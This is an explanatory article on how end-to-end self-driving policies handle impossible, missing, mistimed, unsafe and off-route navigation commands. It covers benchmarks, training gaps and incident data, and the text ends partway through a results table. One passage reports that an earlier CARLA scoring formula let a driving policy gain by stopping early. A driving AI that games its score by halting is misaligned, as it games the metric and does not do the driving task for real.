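# How end-to-end driving systems respond to wrong navigation commands in cities

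## Navigation commands and driving policies that learn from examples

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into a planned path or directly into steering, throttle and brake values. It also takes a navigation signal, which is any input that indicates where to go. This can be an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction", a coordinate on the route, or a sentence from a passenger. A route planner usually computes the signal from a map and the car's position. The signal is sometimes wrong, for instance because the map shows a road that no longer exists. How the car responds depends heavily on the design of the driving system.

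### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

A modular system splits driving into stages that engineers build and test separately. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple one. A perception network labels every pixel of the camera image as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or static object, and another network estimates whether the car is at an intersection. A rule-based planner then switches between five states: road-following, left turn, right turn, straight through an intersection, and hazard stop. A search over the road network gives the planner advice such as "turn left", and the planner uses both this advice and the perception output to decide when to change state. The advice therefore never controls the steering directly. If a pedestrian is in the way, the rules can put the car into hazard stop whatever the route.

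The weakness of this design is that somebody has to write the rules. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Hawke, Shen and colleagues at the London company Wayve thought that hand-written rules suit motorways and modern suburbs, where engineers can list the situations in advance. They doubted that the approach would work on old city streets with double-parked cars and missing lane markings, and they trained a network on human driving instead.

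An end-to-end policy has no separate planner. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grant that removing the planner reduces the errors that build up between modules and makes better use of large datasets, but they point out that it also eliminates the explicit mechanism for settling conflicts between the route and the scene. The network has to learn from data when to follow a navigation signal and when to delay or override it.

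### Why a policy needs a navigation signal

The simplest way to train such a policy is imitation learning, in which a network learns from recordings of people driving to reproduce their actions from the same images. This works for following a lane, where the image more or less determines the right action, but it fails at junctions. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) observe in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that the same view of an intersection is compatible with turning left, turning right and going straight on, so no function from image to action can fit the recordings. They quote Dean Pomerleau, who built one of the earliest neural driving systems and saw its output swing back and forth between the two roads at a fork.

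A network can also fail by averaging the examples it learns from. Suppose half the recorded drivers at a junction steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. If the training loss is the squared error, the single output with the smallest total error is zero degrees, which none of the drivers chose. Even a network that settled on one road would be useless as transport, because the passenger could not tell it which road to take.

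Codevilla and colleagues therefore gave the network the driver's intention as an extra input. Their training data consist of triples (o, c, a). Here o is the observation (the camera image and, where available, the speed), c is the command and a is the action that the expert took. Training looks for the network weights θ that minimise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i, c_i),\ a_i\big)$$

where π is the policy and ℓ measures the gap between its output and the expert's action. In their experiments ℓ was the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. This method is conditional imitation learning. During training the command comes from the expert, much as a driver's indicator announces a turn, and afterwards a passenger or a route planner can supply it. They tested the idea in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale truck. Hawke and colleagues later put it into a full-size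 car, which they trained on about 30 hours of driving and then tested over 35 km of European city streets on routes outside the training data.

The training objective does not force the network to use the command c. Codevilla and colleagues noticed this and also built a branched version, in which each command activates its own output layers.

Every command in the training data describes what the driver was about to do. In the dataset of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the drivers entered the commands themselves to show their intentions. Hawke and colleagues added commands afterwards, based on the route each driver had taken. Neither procedure is designed to produce an example in which the command is "left", no road leads left, and the driver sensibly carries on. Without such examples, training does not directly constrain the steering angle the network outputs in that situation. The recordings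 do cover commands that are only unsafe at that moment, because drivers wait for pedestrians with the indicator on, which gives examples of "left" together with braking.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, instead of from a recorded driver. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a reward that rose with speed and distance travelled towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and overlap onto the pavement or the opposite lane.

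### Commands, target points and sentences

Navigation signals come in three forms. Systems differ in which they accept, and the table follows the listing by Xie and colleagues.

| Form | Example | Systems that take it |
|---|---|---|
| Command, from a small fixed set | "turn left" | UniAD, VAD, ORION, ReCogDrive, MindDrive, SimLingo, SafeDriveVLA |
| Target point, a coordinate relative to the car | 20 m ahead, 3 m to the left | DriveMoE, SimLingo, SafeDriveVLA |
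| Language instruction | "turn right at the next intersection at 8 m/s" | AutoVLA (fixed templates), SimLingo, SafeDriveVLA |

UniAD and VAD are much-cited networks that chain perception, prediction and planning. Most of the others are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built from a model pretrained on images and text. Xie and colleagues report that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already sent a VLA to customers' cars and that NVIDIA is bringing its Alpamayo model to the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

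Dosovitskiy and colleagues used four commands: follow the lane (the default), go straight, turn left and turn right. The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator adds lane changes to the left and right. Commands and target points are less independent than the table suggests. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues explain in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that CARLA's test software reads both from the same position along the planned route, so an error in that position corrupts both.

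### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds recorded sensor data to a policy and scores the path it outputs, but the car never drives that path. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action affects the car's next position and camera image, so a small steering error carries over into the next moment. Closed-loop results are closer to real driving, but researchers mostly obtain them in simulation for safety.

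CARLA is the simulator researchers use most in this field. It is open-source software built on a game engine, and it simulates towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. Bench2Drive consists of 220 short CARLA routes, each built around one difficult event such as a vehicle cutting in. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call it the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the typical route is about 150 metres long, which is too short to test long-term planning, and that models are tested in some of the same towns they were trained in.

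The main result on CARLA routes is the Driving Score,

$$\text{Driving Score} = R \times P$$

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the version behind Bench2Drive, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. This had an odd side effect. CARLA's maintainers found that a policy could gain by stopping early, since driving on risked more in penalties than it earned in distance. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* therefore use P = 1/(1 + Σ c·n), where n counts the infractions of each kind and c is the weight of that kind (1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.40 for a red light). Scores under the two formulas are not comparable.

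On a route with a junction halfway along, a car that runs a red light there but makes the correct turn and finishes scores 100 × 0.70 = 70 under the older formula. A car that waits for green and then takes the wrong exit without hitting anything scores roughly 50 × 1 = 50, because CARLA ends the run once a car is more than 30 metres off its route. Ranking the lawful car lower is reasonable if the aim is to reach the destination. But the Driving Score combines safety with route-following, so an experimenter who gives a policy wrong commands cannot judge safety from the total alone.

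*NAVSIM* (2024) tests driving policies on real recordings. The policy receives sensor data up to a single moment, the car's speed and acceleration, and one of three commands (left, straight or right). It then plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy never gets another image, so the test remains open-loop, although the score depends on simulated outcomes instead of distance from the human driver's path. The test set leaves out trivial scenes. On the remaining scenes, a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22%, and the human driver scores 95%.

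The PDM score for one scene is

$$\text{PDM} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a crash at its current speed and heading. EP measures progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, and C measures comfort. A path with an EP of 0.8 and full marks on the other subscores scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or about 0.92, but it would score 0 if one corner of the car went over the kerb. The benchmark's result is the average score over all scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting averaged subscores into the formula does not recover it.

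This formula omits traffic lights, so a path through a red light can earn full marks if no other vehicle is near. Results from NAVSIM's first version are therefore weak evidence on whether a policy obeys traffic law, even with a correct command. The second version's extended formula, given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), multiplies the score by terms for compliance with traffic lights and driving direction, and adds lane keeping and a further comfort term to the average.

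### Standard benchmarks supply only correct signals

Neither Bench2Drive nor NAVSIM is designed to give a policy wrong navigation commands. In CARLA, the simulator Bench2Drive uses, the command comes from the same route that determines the score. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that each NAVSIM scene comes with only one command, the one the human driver carried out. A high score on either benchmark therefore isn't direct evidence of how a policy responds to a wrong command.

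A high NAVSIM score is not good evidence that a driving policy uses the navigation command. A car in a left-turn lane will probably turn left, and a network can infer that from the image. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random and wrong commands hardly changed the NAVSIM score of Transfuser, a network that combines camera and lidar data. Removing the command raised the score. Wu and colleagues responded to the same problem by measuring command following separately.

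Commands treated as "correct" can also be wrong, because errors enter the data and the test software by accident. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a car goes straight on at a roundabout, but its path swings sideways and the automatic labelling records a left turn. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a timing fault in Bench2Drive. In the training data for UniAD and VAD, the target point sits about 5 metres ahead of the car and moves smoothly, whereas in the test it sits roughly ten times farther away and jumps by tens of metres. The command changes with the target point, so a car may receive "turn right" too early and then "straight" when it is already in the junction. When the models did the steering, matching the test more closely to training raised VAD's Driving Score from 52.49 to 59.32 and UniAD's from 19.76 to 26.06, on a subset of only ten routes.

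They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the model's steering and aims the car at the target point instead. UniAD scored 53.42 with this override and 19.76 without it, while VAD's score barely changed. A dummy driver with no sensors, which held a constant speed and steered towards the target point, scored 48.57. A model can therefore get much of an ordinary score from a correct route signal, with very little driving skill. If the signal were wrong, the controller would steer towards the wrong place, and an observer could easily blame the network.

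A correct command does not guarantee a correct turn. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators and ran six leading models on them. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded 86–95% of the time on NAVSIM's turn scenes. In closed loop, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, compared with 88–100% for the recorded human drives. Late commands did not explain the failures. Most often the car left the road or hit something beside it. For three policies that the team examined closely, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry caused failures in between a fifth and a third of the turns that the policy otherwise passed. Researchers testing wrong commands therefore need to run the same drive with the right command as well, or they will count ordinary bad turns as responses to the wrong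 command.

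## Kinds of wrong command and where they come from

How a car should respond to a wrong command depends on what is wrong with it. The car has to override a "turn left" that would send it into a wall, but it should follow one that leads down an ordinary street away from the destination. The table lists five kinds of wrong command and how a careful human driver would respond to each.

| Kind | Example in the street | What a careful driver does |
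|---|---|---|
| Impossible | "Turn left" beside an unbroken row of houses | Continues along the lane, or takes an available road if there is a junction |
| Missing | "Follow lane" as the car reaches a T-junction | Slows down and takes a lawful exit, or stops before the junction |
| Mistimed | "Turn right" one side street too early, or just after the turn | Turns at the intended street if it is clear which one that is; after a missed turn, drives on |
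| Unsafe | "Turn left" while a pedestrian is crossing, or at a "no left turn" sign | Waits for the pedestrian, then turns; at the sign, takes another road |
| Off-route | "Turn left" at an open crossroads when the destination is to the right | Turns left |

Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, studied commands to turn where there is no road and T-junctions where no turn command arrives. They call both "unsafe", a word the table uses more narrowly. They think the policy should detect that it cannot carry out the command and choose a safe action instead. Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, expect a human driver with a wrong command at a junction either to stop before it or to take one of the available roads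 at random. They count a stop in the middle of the junction as unsafe. Stopping before the junction holds up the traffic behind, which in a city is usually a bigger problem than the detour a random choice may cause.

Mistimed commands overlap with the other kinds. An early "turn right" is impossible if there is no opening yet, unsafe if the nearest opening is the exit of a one-way street, and off-route if that opening is an ordinary side street. In the last case, nothing in the camera image shows that the command refers to the next street along. The British government's Ready to Pass guidance for learner drivers, *Independent driving and using a sat nav*, advises planning ahead to avoid late decisions. A policy that receives one command at a time can do this only if the command arrives early enough and clearly identifies the turn.

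### Obeying off-route commands and waiting on unsafe ones

A policy usually cannot detect an off-route command, because its inputs are the camera images, the car's speed and the command, but not the destination. Suppose the destination is to the right of a crossroads, both roads are open, and the planner outputs "left". The policy has the same inputs as on a trip where left is correct, so a policy that rejected the wrong command would also reject a correct one. Following the wrong command does little harm in a city, because the planner can compute a new route from the next street.

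Trying to correct a navigation mistake on the spot can be more dangerous than the mistake. The law firm Irwin Mitchell reported a 2015 poll for the insurer Direct Line and the road safety charity Brake in which 15% of sat-nav users admitted to illegal or risky manoeuvres to correct a mistake.

Unsafe commands are different because the reason for rejecting them is visible, or should be. The policy has to distinguish temporary obstacles from lasting prohibitions. If a pedestrian is crossing the side street, "turn left" is still the right command, and the car only has to wait a few seconds. Driving straight on would also avoid the pedestrian, but the car would leave its route unnecessarily. If a "no left turn" sign prohibits the turn, waiting does not help, and the car has to take another road.

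Commands that are unsafe only because of traffic can occur even when the map and planner are working correctly. A route planner that uses only a map and the car's position has no information about pedestrians, so it will still output "turn left" when someone is crossing. These commands are therefore probably the most common of the five kinds by far. They also need a longer test than the others. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path, and over four seconds a car that is waiting to turn can look the same as one that has abandoned the turn.

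### Outdated maps and missing turn restrictions

Much of the evidence on wrong navigation comes from human drivers. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, found no official database of accidents involving navigation devices, so they built one from English-language news stories published since 2010. After they removed opinion columns and duplicates, 158 incidents remained, in which 52 people died. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified what had gone wrong with the technology, which the articles made clear in about 120 cases.

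In 64 of those cases, information about a road was missing from the map or wrong. That information was the road's width, surface or other physical condition in 30 cases, the height of a bridge in 17, a traffic rule such as "no left turn" in 5, and a temporary blockage in 3. Only 5 of the 120 incidents happened because a road or other object was itself missing or wrong on the map. Lin and colleagues conclude that map companies may be adding roads faster than they add the information needed to route vehicles over them safely.

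The low-bridge incidents mostly involved lorries, and many of the bad surfaces were dirt roads, so the proportions would be different for cars in a city. Newspapers may also report fatal accidents more readily than harmless ones. Lin and colleagues say they don't know what share of all incidents their collection contains, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen.

TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* (2026) reports a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the breakdown company RAC. Among sat-nav users, 11% said their device had directed them the wrong way along a one-way street, and 19% said they had nearly got stuck in a dead end. The one-way street instruction is an unsafe command because the road is physically open but the law forbids driving that way. The survey figures are percentages of users, not journeys, so someone who met one such error in ten years of daily use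 counts the same as someone who meets one every week.

Maps also show roads that cars cannot use. Hogg (2024) describes in *Fortune* how satellite navigation guided drivers in Edinburgh down a flight of steps. CarExpert reports that the family of Philip Paxson alleges Google Maps directed him over a bridge in North Carolina that had collapsed nine years earlier. He drove off the edge in darkness and rain and drowned. FrankOVD's summary of the lawsuit on Slashdot, *Google Sued Over Fatal Google Maps Error*, adds that the bridge had no barricade and that Google had allegedly received warnings two years before. The case shows why an impossible command can be hard to reject, since the only warning was the absence of road in the headlights.

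### Road works and closures

A road closure makes a correct map wrong overnight. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *D2HDMap* that even the detailed maps made for automated cars mislead them around construction and temporary lanes. The RAC's head of policy says in *Drivers say 'road ahead closed' signs are 'uninformative'* that sat-navs sometimes miss emergency closures. Zurich had many closures at once during the 2024 cycling world championships, and the city police partly blamed the resulting chaos on wrong route suggestions from Google Maps, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*.

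Road closures are common. Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of drivers had detoured onto a rural road in the past year because of a closure. The survey does not show how many of their navigation devices already had the closure on the map.

A command to enter a closed street is impossible if a barrier blocks the whole road, and unsafe if only a sign forbids entry. The response is the same in both cases, because the street is unlikely to reopen while the car waits. Human drivers often respond differently. In the RAC's poll of 1,672 people, only 30% said they always follow the diversion signs after a "road ahead closed" sign. Of those who don't, 52% said they follow their sat-nav, and 34% said they drive on in the hope that the closed road is a different one.

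### Positioning error

Tall buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others. A reflected signal travels farther than a direct one, so the receiver computes a position that is off to one side. Navigation software tries to correct such errors by map matching, which moves the measured position onto the nearest road. This works well unless the nearest road is a parallel street, in which case the software gives commands for that street instead of the one the car is on.

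Lin and colleagues think map matching contributed to three incidents in which people drove along a railway track beside a road, and to a few in which they drove on the wrong side of a divided road. The device would have shown the car on the correct road throughout. They inferred this from the layout of each place, and the causes they recorded do not include positioning error itself.

Shon and colleagues measured how much position errors reduce the accuracy of a network that uses a map to help it find lane lines, road edges and crossings in camera images. They added random errors to the position in recordings from Boston and Singapore. The network's accuracy score fell from 44.8 to 38.8 with errors of typically half a metre, and to 31.8 with errors of typically 2 metres. A 5-degree error in the car's heading, which displaces a junction 30 metres ahead by about 2.6 metres, reduced the score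 to 34.7. The errors were simulated, so the results show how sensitive such a network is to them, not how far off a receiver is between tall buildings.

Errors of this size matter much less for a turn command than for a target point. At 30 mph (48 km/h) a car covers about 13 metres per second, so a 2-metre error along the road shifts a turn command by 0.15 seconds. A 2-metre sideways error moves a target point by more than half the width of a typical city lane. Larger errors can move a command to the wrong side street. Carton and colleagues note that if the signal disappears, the navigation system may not detect that the car is approaching a junction. The policy then keeps receiving "follow lane", which counts as a missing command.

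### Delay between the planner and the car

A correct command can also reach the car at the wrong place because of a delay. Laptop Mag's *Most Drivers Who Used GPS Got Lost, Michelin Survey Finds*, from 2013, describes devices that announced "turn left now" about five seconds too late. A car at 30 mph travels about 67 metres in that time, which can be more than the distance between two side streets in an old city centre. In simulation, the timing fault that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found in Bench2Drive makes commands change too early.

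The best-documented case happened on the A5, a fast main road outside the English city of Milton Keynes. In November 2023 Amal Ahmed, who was following spoken directions, drove the wrong way down a slip road onto the A5 and collided head-on with Tracey Haybittle. Both women died. The coroner found that the map display was correct but that the spoken commands were likely to confuse drivers (Cummings, 2024, *Tracey Haybittle*).

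The route was right. Apple (2024) found no data or routing error. National Highways (2024), the body that runs England's major roads, drove the junction with Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, and none of them sent the car past a no-entry sign. But the spoken instruction came just as the car reached the top of the wrong slip road, so a driver who obeyed at once turned too early. Police at the scene saw three other vehicles attempt the same turn, according to Highways News' *Sat navs*. The coroner in *Amal Ahmed* (2023) describes large numbers of drivers entering the slip road the wrong way without seeing the signs.

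TomTom (2024) replayed its own instructions for the junction at 60 and 30 mph. Speed matters because a car travels twice as far at 60 mph as at 30 while the device speaks the same sentence. The early command was unsafe because the nearer opening was a one-way road. An early command could cause the same problem in a city wherever two openings lie close together. The BBC's *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash* reports that Google and Apple later agreed to change their spoken prompts, and that TomTom said it had recently changed its own.

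### Passengers

Passengers often make a mistake before the trip starts by choosing the wrong destination. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a couple who wanted the ferry port of Puttgarden and drove to Puttgarten, on a different German island. Lin and colleagues attribute 8 of their incidents to the choice of a similarly named place, and 7 to wrong coordinates for a correctly named one. One group of skiers ended up 715 km from their resort. Every turn on such a trip can be safe and lawful, so the policy should carry it out. The error is best caught on the destination screen, which is why the AA, a British motoring organisation, advises drivers to check that they have picked the right Farnborough.

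Following a navigation command is not always safe outside cities. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. To avoid this, an automated car would have needed to notice the state of the road.

Spoken commands can also be misheard. If the car mishears "left" as "right", the command is off-route when both roads are open and impossible when there is no road to the right. Lin and colleagues had no category for this error, so their counts don't show how often it happens. Passengers can also deliberately ask for something dangerous, which matters mainly for policies that accept ordinary language.

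### Deliberate interference

Someone outside the car can also cause a wrong command by broadcasting false satellite signals that make the receiver compute a false position. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most automated vehicles now in use have receivers that cannot check whether a signal is authentic, and warns that an attacker could cause a wrong turn or guide a vehicle to another destination. The study added simulated attacks to recorded drives, so it provides no estimate of how often real attacks happen on the road.

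A policy that rejects impossible and unsafe commands would still be vulnerable to the second kind of attack, because each turn towards the attacker's destination may be safe and lawful, and the policy should obey off-route commands. Protecting against this attack requires checking the position signal itself.

### How human drivers miss the error

Real drivers often fall short of the careful driver in the table. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* (Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which a navigation aid gave five correct directions and then told participants to make an illegal left turn. Despite clear signs, 79.5% of participants made the turn, and 72.7% of those said they did so because of the device.

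The drivers may not all have knowingly broken the law. *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task* (Kennedy, 2012) used what looks like the same design and found that 59 of 76 drivers failed to notice the "no left turn" sign. The two results may come from the same experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence. Together they suggest that a driver who turns illegally may have missed the sign, or may have seen it and trusted the device more. A network can fail in the same two ways, and better perception would fix only the first.

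Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes told some of 41 students that their navigation aid was 75% reliable and the others that it was 95% reliable. The stated reliability made no significant difference to the students' speed, distance or success in completing the trip. This is weak evidence that warnings don't work, because the team did not report how often the students obeyed the aid, and the aid's one unexpected direction led to a usable alternative route.

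Unfamiliar surroundings probably make errors harder to catch. Among the incidents Lin and colleagues collected for which the articles gave enough information, 78% involved people from outside the area, although people also use navigation more away from home. One woman who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area and had assumed the road was fine. The instructions also take up attention. In an experiment reported by the NZ Herald, people following complicated directions drove faster and were less likely to notice pedestrians about to step out.

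Drivers describe themselves as more sceptical than this. In the RAC's sat-nav survey, only 12% said they follow instructions without question, and 89% said they sometimes ignore them. But ignoring a device to find a quicker way is a different skill from noticing that its next instruction is illegal. In its reply to the coroner, Google (2024) stressed that drivers must always obey signs and signals. In a car without a driver, the policy has to obey them. If it learned by imitating recordings that include drivers who obeyed a bad instruction, it will have been trained on their mistakes too.

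### Which sources produce which kinds

| Source | Kinds it mainly produces | Known frequency or size |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong road on the map | Impossible, missing | 5 of about 120 incidents (Lin and colleagues); 19% of UK users nearly stuck in a dead end (TaxiPoint) |
| Missing turn restriction | Unsafe | 5 of about 120 incidents; 11% of UK users sent the wrong way down a one-way street |
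| Road works | Impossible, unsafe | 3 of about 120 incidents involved a temporary blockage |
| Positioning error | Mistimed, missing, off-route | Map matching suspected in three railway incidents and a few wrong-side ones |
| Delay | Mistimed | About 13 metres for each second at 30 mph |
| Passengers | Off-route, sometimes impossible or unsafe | 15 of about 120 incidents involved a wrong place or wrong coordinates |
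| Deliberate interference | Off-route, mistimed | No frequency from Aldeen and colleagues |

None of these figures is a rate per command or per kilometre. For missing and mistimed commands, the surveys and the incident collection do not report what share of drivers experienced them, so their frequency is unknown. The data on off-route commands are little better. In the 2013 Michelin survey, 63% of American GPS users said that confusing or incorrect directions had led them astray, 4.4 times on average, but that figure combines all kinds of error and is more than a decade old. An experiment that gives a driving policy equal numbers of each kind of wrong command can therefore show which kinds it handles badly, but not how often it would fail on real streets.

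## Turn commands: how they enter the network and what happens when they are wrong

With CARLA's four basic commands, a turn command carries only two bits of information, while the camera image contains many thousands of pixels. Engineers usually encode the command as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position for the current command, so "turn left" might be (0, 0, 1, 0). How a car responds to a wrong command depends partly on where this vector enters the network and partly on which combinations of street and command the training data contained.

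### Joined and branched inputs

Codevilla and colleagues built both of the classic designs. In the joined design, one module turns the camera image i into a list of numbers I(i), another does the same for the speed m, and another for the command c. The network puts the three lists end to end and feeds them to a control module A, which outputs steering and acceleration:

$$a = A\big(\langle I(i),\ M(m),\ C(c)\rangle\big)$$

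This formula does not force the output to depend on c. If the weights that A applies to C(c) are close to zero, every command produces the same steering angle. Training moves those weights away from zero only as far as the command helps to predict what the driver did, and on most frames it helps little. Between junctions, for instance, the command is nearly always "follow lane".

The branched design has no command module. It has one copy of the control module for each command, and the command selects the copy that drives the car:

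$$a = A^{c}\big(\langle I(i),\ M(m)\rangle\big)$$

All branches receive the same image features, but each has its own weights, so changing the command always changes which part of the network computes the steering. Branching therefore forces the network to use the command, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will follow it. The "left" branch still receives the image and the speed, and it can learn to stay in the lane until the car reaches the junction or to brake for a pedestrian. It turns left because nearly all its training examples ended in a left turn.

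Codevilla and colleagues trained the branched and joined networks on the same two hours of simulated driving and tested each on 50 trips per town. The branched network reached its destination on 88% of trips in the training town and 64% in a new one, compared with 78% and 52% for the joined network. On their model truck, the joined network missed 11.1% of the turns and the branched one missed none, averaged over three runs of a route with 14 intersections. However, the joined network drove farther between infractions in the training town, 3.97 km compared with 2.34 km. This may overstate how well it drives, since a car that misses turns can end up on an easier route.

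Both designs are still in use. According to Hua and colleagues, UniAD and TransFuser add the command to their other inputs, while VAD computes a path for every possible command and then uses the one that matches the command given, which is effectively branching.

A joined command can have almost no effect on average but a dangerous effect in a particular place. In tests by Hua and colleagues, TransFuser's PDM score was 84.0 with correct commands and 84.2–84.7 with missing, random or fixed ones. They state that all these results use identical training parameters, which suggests they retrained the network for each setting. If so, the networks tested without correct commands were also trained without them. The scores would then show only that NAVSIM scenes rarely require a command, not that a network trained on correct commands is unaffected by wrong ones.

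Two examples from the officially released TransFuser network suggest that it can also fail when the command differs from what the human driver did. At a roundabout where the driver had gone left, the network responded to "turn right" with a path against the traffic. At an open intersection where the driver had turned right, it followed neither "go forward" nor "turn left". No one could have predicted from its average score which failure would occur where.

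### The pairs that training data lack

Impossible commands are absent from the recordings, and the training objective therefore leaves the response to them open. Take two policies, π and π′, which produce identical outputs for every recorded pair of scene and command. They differ only beside an unbroken row of houses with the command "turn left", where π stays in its lane and π′ steers into a wall. No such pair is in the data, so

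$$\sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i),\ a_i\big) = \sum_i \ell\big(\pi'(o_i, c_i),\ a_i\big)$$

and the training loss gives no reason to prefer the policy that stays in its lane. Which one comes out depends on the structure of the network, its random starting weights, and how its behaviour on similar images carries over to this one.

In a branched network the gap is easier to locate, because the loss splits into a separate sum for each command k:

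$$L = \sum_k\ \sum_{i:\,c_i = k} \ell\big(A^{k}(J(o_i)),\ a_i\big)$$

Here J stands for the shared layers that process the image and speed. The weights of the "left" branch appear only in the terms where the command was "left", so training adjusts them only on approaches to real left turns. A branch that steers left whenever the road opens out could fit these examples well, and so could one that looks for the kerb of the side street and follows it round. The two behave very differently when there is no side street, but the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. The shared layers learn from every command, so information about walls and pavements is available to the "left" branch, but no example requires the branch to use it to reject a turn.

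A missing command exposes the same kind of gap in the training data, because the "follow lane" branch has few or no examples of a lane that ends. Its examples come from the stretches between junctions, where the lane continues. At a T-junction, where the road ends, the recorded command would normally be "left" or "right".

A mistimed command can also create a rare combination of an ordinary command and an ordinary road layout. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) shows a road that bends left between lane dividers shortly before a right-hand merge onto a highway, with the "turn right" command already active. The SparseDrive planner immediately plots a path to the right, into the divider. This is a single hand-picked example from a paper that proposes a competing planner, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

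The argument also applies to lawful commands. NAVSIM stores one command per scene, so if the driver went left at a crossroads, the training data doesn't include "turn right" for that scene. Wu and colleagues found that some planners fail to follow over 30% of such feasible alternatives.

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) goes beyond a fixed set of recordings by training one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The teacher receives an exact map of the surroundings with every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light on it, while the student receives only a camera image and the speed. Because the teacher has a branch for every command, it can supply four outputs for each moment of driving, including one for turning left. The student's "left" branch therefore does train on places without a left turn. But the teacher itself learned from about four hours of driving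 by a hand-written autopilot, with one command per frame. Those recordings lack examples of "left" where there is no left turn, so the teacher's output for "left" beside a wall is a guess, which the student learns to copy.

Reinforcement learning can also leave out wrong commands when its designers draw the commands from the map. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), the simulator picked a random manoeuvre at each intersection from those the road layout allowed, so the car never received an impossible command. Its training did include other failures. An episode ended with a reward of −1 whenever the car hit something, ran a red light, stood still for no reason or strayed more than 2 metres from the middle of its lane. Adding impossible commands would take more than extra trials, because the reward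 compares the car's position with an ideal path, and someone would first have to decide what the car should do when told to turn left into a wall. Wang, Ścibior and Wood made that decision and deliberately added the missing cases, a method called command augmentation.

None of this shows that a wrong command will cause a crash, because a network may generalise sensibly to pairs of scenes and commands it never trained on. Finding out requires testing the network with wrong commands.

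### The 2021 wrong-command benchmark

Carton and colleagues presented such a test at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in July 2021. They knew of no earlier evaluation of this kind, although Wang, Ścibior and Wood had studied the same problem two years before. The experiment is small and old, but it is still useful because it separates impossible commands from missing ones and reports the results by junction.

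The tests took place in CARLA's Town01, where the agents had also trained, at noon in clear weather and with no other traffic. They covered ten junctions without a right turn, ten without a left turn and ten without a road straight ahead. Each short drive began just before the junction. Each agent drove every junction twice, once with the impossible command and once with "follow lane", for a total of 60 drives per agent. A drive counted as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

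Two of the five agents came from other teams. LBC is the camera-only student from *Learning by cheating*, and MaRLn is the agent of Toromanoff and colleagues. Carton and colleagues trained the other three themselves by reinforcement learning, all with branched outputs:

- The segmentation-input agent received no photograph. The simulator supplied an error-free map of the camera view in which every pixel had a label such as road or pavement.
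- The image-input agent received the camera image, and its image-processing layers had first learned to produce such labels.
- The auxiliary-task agent also received the camera image. It learned to label the image and to drive at the same time, with some layers serving both tasks.

Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many drives out of ten were unsafe, first with the impossible command and then with "follow lane". The last column shows the range of success rates on ordinary trips with correct commands and no traffic, across familiar and new towns and weather.

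| Agent | No right turn | No left turn | No road ahead | Unsafe, of 60 | Ordinary trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 10, 8 | 23 | 98–100% |
| MaRLn | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 13 | 98–100% |
| Segmentation input | 0, 0 | 10, 6 | 9, 10 | 35 | 100% |
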